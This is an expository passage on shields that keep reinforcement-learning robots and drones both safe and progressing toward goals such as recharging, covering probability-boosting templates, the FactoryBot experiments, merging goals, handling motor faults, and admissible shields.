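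An ordinary shield could not enforce the last part by blocking individual actions, because driving past the charger to the shelves is harmless on any one occasion. The robot fails only if it does so forever. If one route to the charger has a door that people may shut every time, the robot could also try that route forever without arriving, so the group of actions must include a different route.

The template requires a graph of the states each action may lead to, but not the probabilities. In the worst case, computing the template takes no longer than finding a single successful policy with standard methods. The template excludes some successful policies, which matters when operators add goals later.

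### Raising the odds of a neglected action

The shield supervises a learned policy that assigns a probability $\mu(a)$ to each action $a$. It keeps a counter $n_a$ for each co-live action, which records how often the robot has taken it. For each live group $H$, a counter $n_H$ records how often the robot has been at one of the group's starting places without taking any of its actions. The shield then changes the probabilities to

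$$\mu''(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a)-\gamma\,n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a)+\gamma\,n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H,\end{cases}$$

and leaves all other actions as they are. The number $\gamma$ is the enforcement setting. The shield replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a small threshold $\theta$ and rescales again. When the robot takes an action from a live group, that group's counter returns to zero.

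Suppose the policy at a junction chooses the shelves with probability 0.9 and the charger with probability 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. After one visit without charging, the charger's value rises to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The two values add up to 1.5, so the robot turns towards the charger with probability 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. After a second such visit, the charger's value is 1.1 and the total is 2, so the probability rises to 0.55.

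| Earlier visits without charging | Shelves | Charger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The probability that the robot turns towards the charger at least once in its first four visits is about 0.91. Without the shield it would be 0.34, and with a gentler setting of $\gamma=0.05$ it would be 0.51. The setting can change during the mission, so an operator might keep it low while the battery is full and raise it as the charge runs down.

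The threshold turns a high probability into certainty. With $\theta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the probability of choosing the shelves falls to the threshold after 34 visits without charging, and the shield then removes that option. For any policy at all, the counter can reach at most

$$\frac{1/\theta-1}{\gamma}=\frac{19}{0.5}=38.$$

Co-live actions become unavailable in a similar way. If the policy chooses the loading bay with probability 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, that action is unavailable after three uses, and its counter never returns to zero.

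### What "eventually" leaves open

Anand and colleagues prove that a robot behind this shield completes its mission if it starts in the winning region, the set of states from which the mission is achievable. The guarantee holds on every possible run if the designer treats the uncertain outcomes of actions as an opponent's moves, and with probability one if the designer treats them as chance. The policy must give every action a positive probability, but a designer can easily adjust a policy that does not.

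Like other guarantees that depend only on the transition graph, this one still holds when probabilities change, but it can fail when new transitions appear. The proof also assumes that $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are fixed, so an operator who kept lowering $\gamma$ could delay the robot's visit to the charger forever.

The theorem sets no deadline for reaching the charger. The limit of 38 applies to visits to one junction, and the limits multiply if the robot has to make several correct turns in a row. If the charger is three turns away and every wrong turn leads back to the first junction, the robot could pass that junction more than 50,000 times before it reaches the charger. Such a run is extremely unlikely, but the theorem does not rule it out, and the battery would be empty long before then. To guarantee that the robot charges in time, a designer has to include the battery level in the model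 and make the deadline a safety rule.

In many buildings, the guarantee with probability one also adds little to what an unshielded robot achieves. If the robot can get from any place to any other, and its policy gives every action a positive probability, it will wander back to the charger again and again with probability one, as Anand and colleagues point out. The shield makes these visits more frequent.

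They measured this in FactoryBot, a set of 383 random grid worlds between 5 × 5 and 13 × 13 cells. They trained a robot to collect as much reward per step as possible, ignoring a set of goal cells it also had to keep visiting. The robot then ran for 100,000 steps, either behind the new shield or using a simple alternative that made its choices more random.

At similar levels of reward, the shielded robot visited the goal much more often. The unshielded robot reached the goal only by accident, so more randomness could not raise its frequency of visits above a very low level. As $\gamma$ increased, the shielded robot's visits became steadily more frequent, while its reward fell.

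The reward fell faster in the 189 grids where the goal was far from the rewards than in the 194 where it was close, because each visit to the goal took more steps. In a 10 × 10 grid, the distance was 7 to 9 cells in the first group and 1 to 2 in the second, so one round trip every 100 steps takes up at least 14 steps in the first group but may take as few as 2 in the second. Anand and colleagues also prove that a small enough $\gamma$ and $\theta$ keep the average reward as close to the unshielded level as the designer likes, provided that the robot can get from anywhere to anywhere and can fulfil the mission from every state. However, visits to the goal then become rarer.

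In a second test, the shield guided a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely but not necessarily on the landing pad. A shield that enforces only safety can prevent a crash but cannot bring the lander to the pad. Recordings show the lander with and without the new shield, but Anand and colleagues give no success rates. They also did not compare their shield with the most closely related ones, because the software for those was unavailable.

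### Adding a goal on the way

In FactoryBot, a user can add walls and goals while the robot is running. For a new goal, the program computes a template for that goal alone and merges it with the existing template, whereas Zudaire and colleagues' drone needed a whole new controller for a new mission.

The guarantee continues only if, at that moment, the robot is in the combined winning region, where it can still achieve all its goals together and not just each one separately. For example, a robot at a fork between two one-way corridors could patrol either one forever, but not both. This restriction is minor for most ground robots because they can usually drive back the way they came, so a new goal is rarely unreachable. A new wall is more dangerous because it can cut the robot off from goals it already has.

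Merged templates can also contradict each other. If the old mission requires the robot to stop using the loading bay and a new one requires regular visits there, the same turn may be both co-live and the only action in a live group. The merging method, from Anand, Nayak and Schmuck's *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023), adds a requirement that the robot eventually stop visiting the junction where the conflict occurs, then recomputes the templates. This works if there is another route to the loading bay.

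The method never returns a wrong template, but it can miss a solution. Suppose the first mission allows the robot either to patrol room B or to wait in room A forever, and the second requires it to eventually stop visiting B. Waiting in A satisfies both. But the template for the first mission may contain only the patrol, and the method then reports that the missions are incompatible.

This did not happen in any of the more than 1,400 test games in the 2023 paper. When the goals arrived one at a time, the program took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for an established method that started again each time. It was faster in 97% of the games, but it ran out of time in two, while the established method always finished. The games were abstract and adapted from a software competition, so the results show that merging is fast but not how often robot missions conflict.

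If no policy can meet all the goals, at least one goal has to be relaxed. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shield that revises its specification when an assumption about the environment fails, and weakens the goals only when necessary. The robot's owner would still have to accept any weaker goal. In two case studies, a mine pump and the arcade game Seaquest, learners using this shield earned close to the best possible reward.

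A template also lets a robot adapt without recomputation. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends the idea to robots that move at the same time. In its example, one robot estimates how another tends to move and adjusts the probabilities of its own moves within the template. It reaches its goal much faster, and the guarantee does not depend on the estimate.

### Losing a motor

A template can also help when a robot loses an action. If the turn towards the charger fails permanently, the shield marks it as unsafe. The robot can immediately use another action from the same live group if the template offers one. Otherwise, the program removes the failed action from the graph and computes a new template. This procedure always finds a solution if one exists, but there may be no solution if the robot needs the failed motor to reach its goal.

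Some faults are intermittent, such as a lift that is sometimes out of service. The shield excludes the affected action only while it is unavailable. The guarantee holds if every state has another permitted action that never fails and the lift is repeatedly working when the robot is there. It does not cover a lift that is out of service every time the robot arrives.

In the 2023 paper, Anand and colleagues tested more than 200 games by making random actions unavailable. Even with 30% of actions missing, most games produced no conflict, and any conflicts affected very few states. Real faults are less evenly spread; a broken steering motor, for example, might remove every left turn in the building, which could cause far more conflicts than the same number of random losses.

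### When recovery depends on the operator

Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, examine what happens after a shield overrules a command. In their scenario, a human operator and a planning program send a drone between 15 waypoints on a map. The shield enforces six rules. For example, the drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps and be back at its landing site within ten steps once its battery is low. Because these rules have deadlines, they are safety properties, and the shield can enforce them without live groups.

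Suppose the planner orders the drone to stay at waypoint 12, inside the restricted zone. The shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead. The planner continues as if the drone were still at 12 and orders it to 13, which has no direct connection to 15. The shield has to route the drone through 14, which puts the drone a step behind. If the operator keeps changing the destination, the drone may keep falling behind forever.

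An earlier type of shield, called "k-stabilising", guarantees that such deviations end within $k$ steps. No such shield exists for this map, for any $k$, because the operator can keep moving the target. An admissible shield guarantees the smallest possible number of steps wherever a limit can be guaranteed. Elsewhere, it chooses the correction that could end the deviation soonest if the operator and planner cooperate. For instance, if they let the drone wait at 13, it catches up from 14 in one step. The safety rules hold whether or not they cooperate.

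The older shields were also designed on the assumption that no second error would occur during recovery. If one did, they still enforced the rules but no longer limited the length of their deviations. Admissible shields can recover from any number of errors.

| Waypoints | Rules enforced | Fewest steps to recover, with cooperation | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Use existing connections | 3 | 0.5 s |
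| 15 | Use existing connections | 5 | 12 s |
| 15 | The same, plus rules on radio contact, restricted zones and an adversary's path | 5 | 28 s |
| 31 | The same four rules | 6 | 238 s |
| 15 | Use existing connections and return when the battery is low | 7 | 690 s |

The return rule makes the shield slow to compute because the shield must track how many of the ten steps remain. Humphrey and colleagues list no result for all six rules together. An operator who added the return rule in flight would have to wait more than eleven minutes for the new shield. If each step takes less than a minute, that wait is longer than the deadline the rule is meant to enforce.

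The same idea might help the ground vehicle that gets stuck among obstacles. Its shield could choose the action that would let the learned controller resume its route soonest, rather than the numerically closest action. This would work only if the controller responded to the vehicle's new position, because a controller that kept proposing the same blocked action would leave the vehicle stuck.
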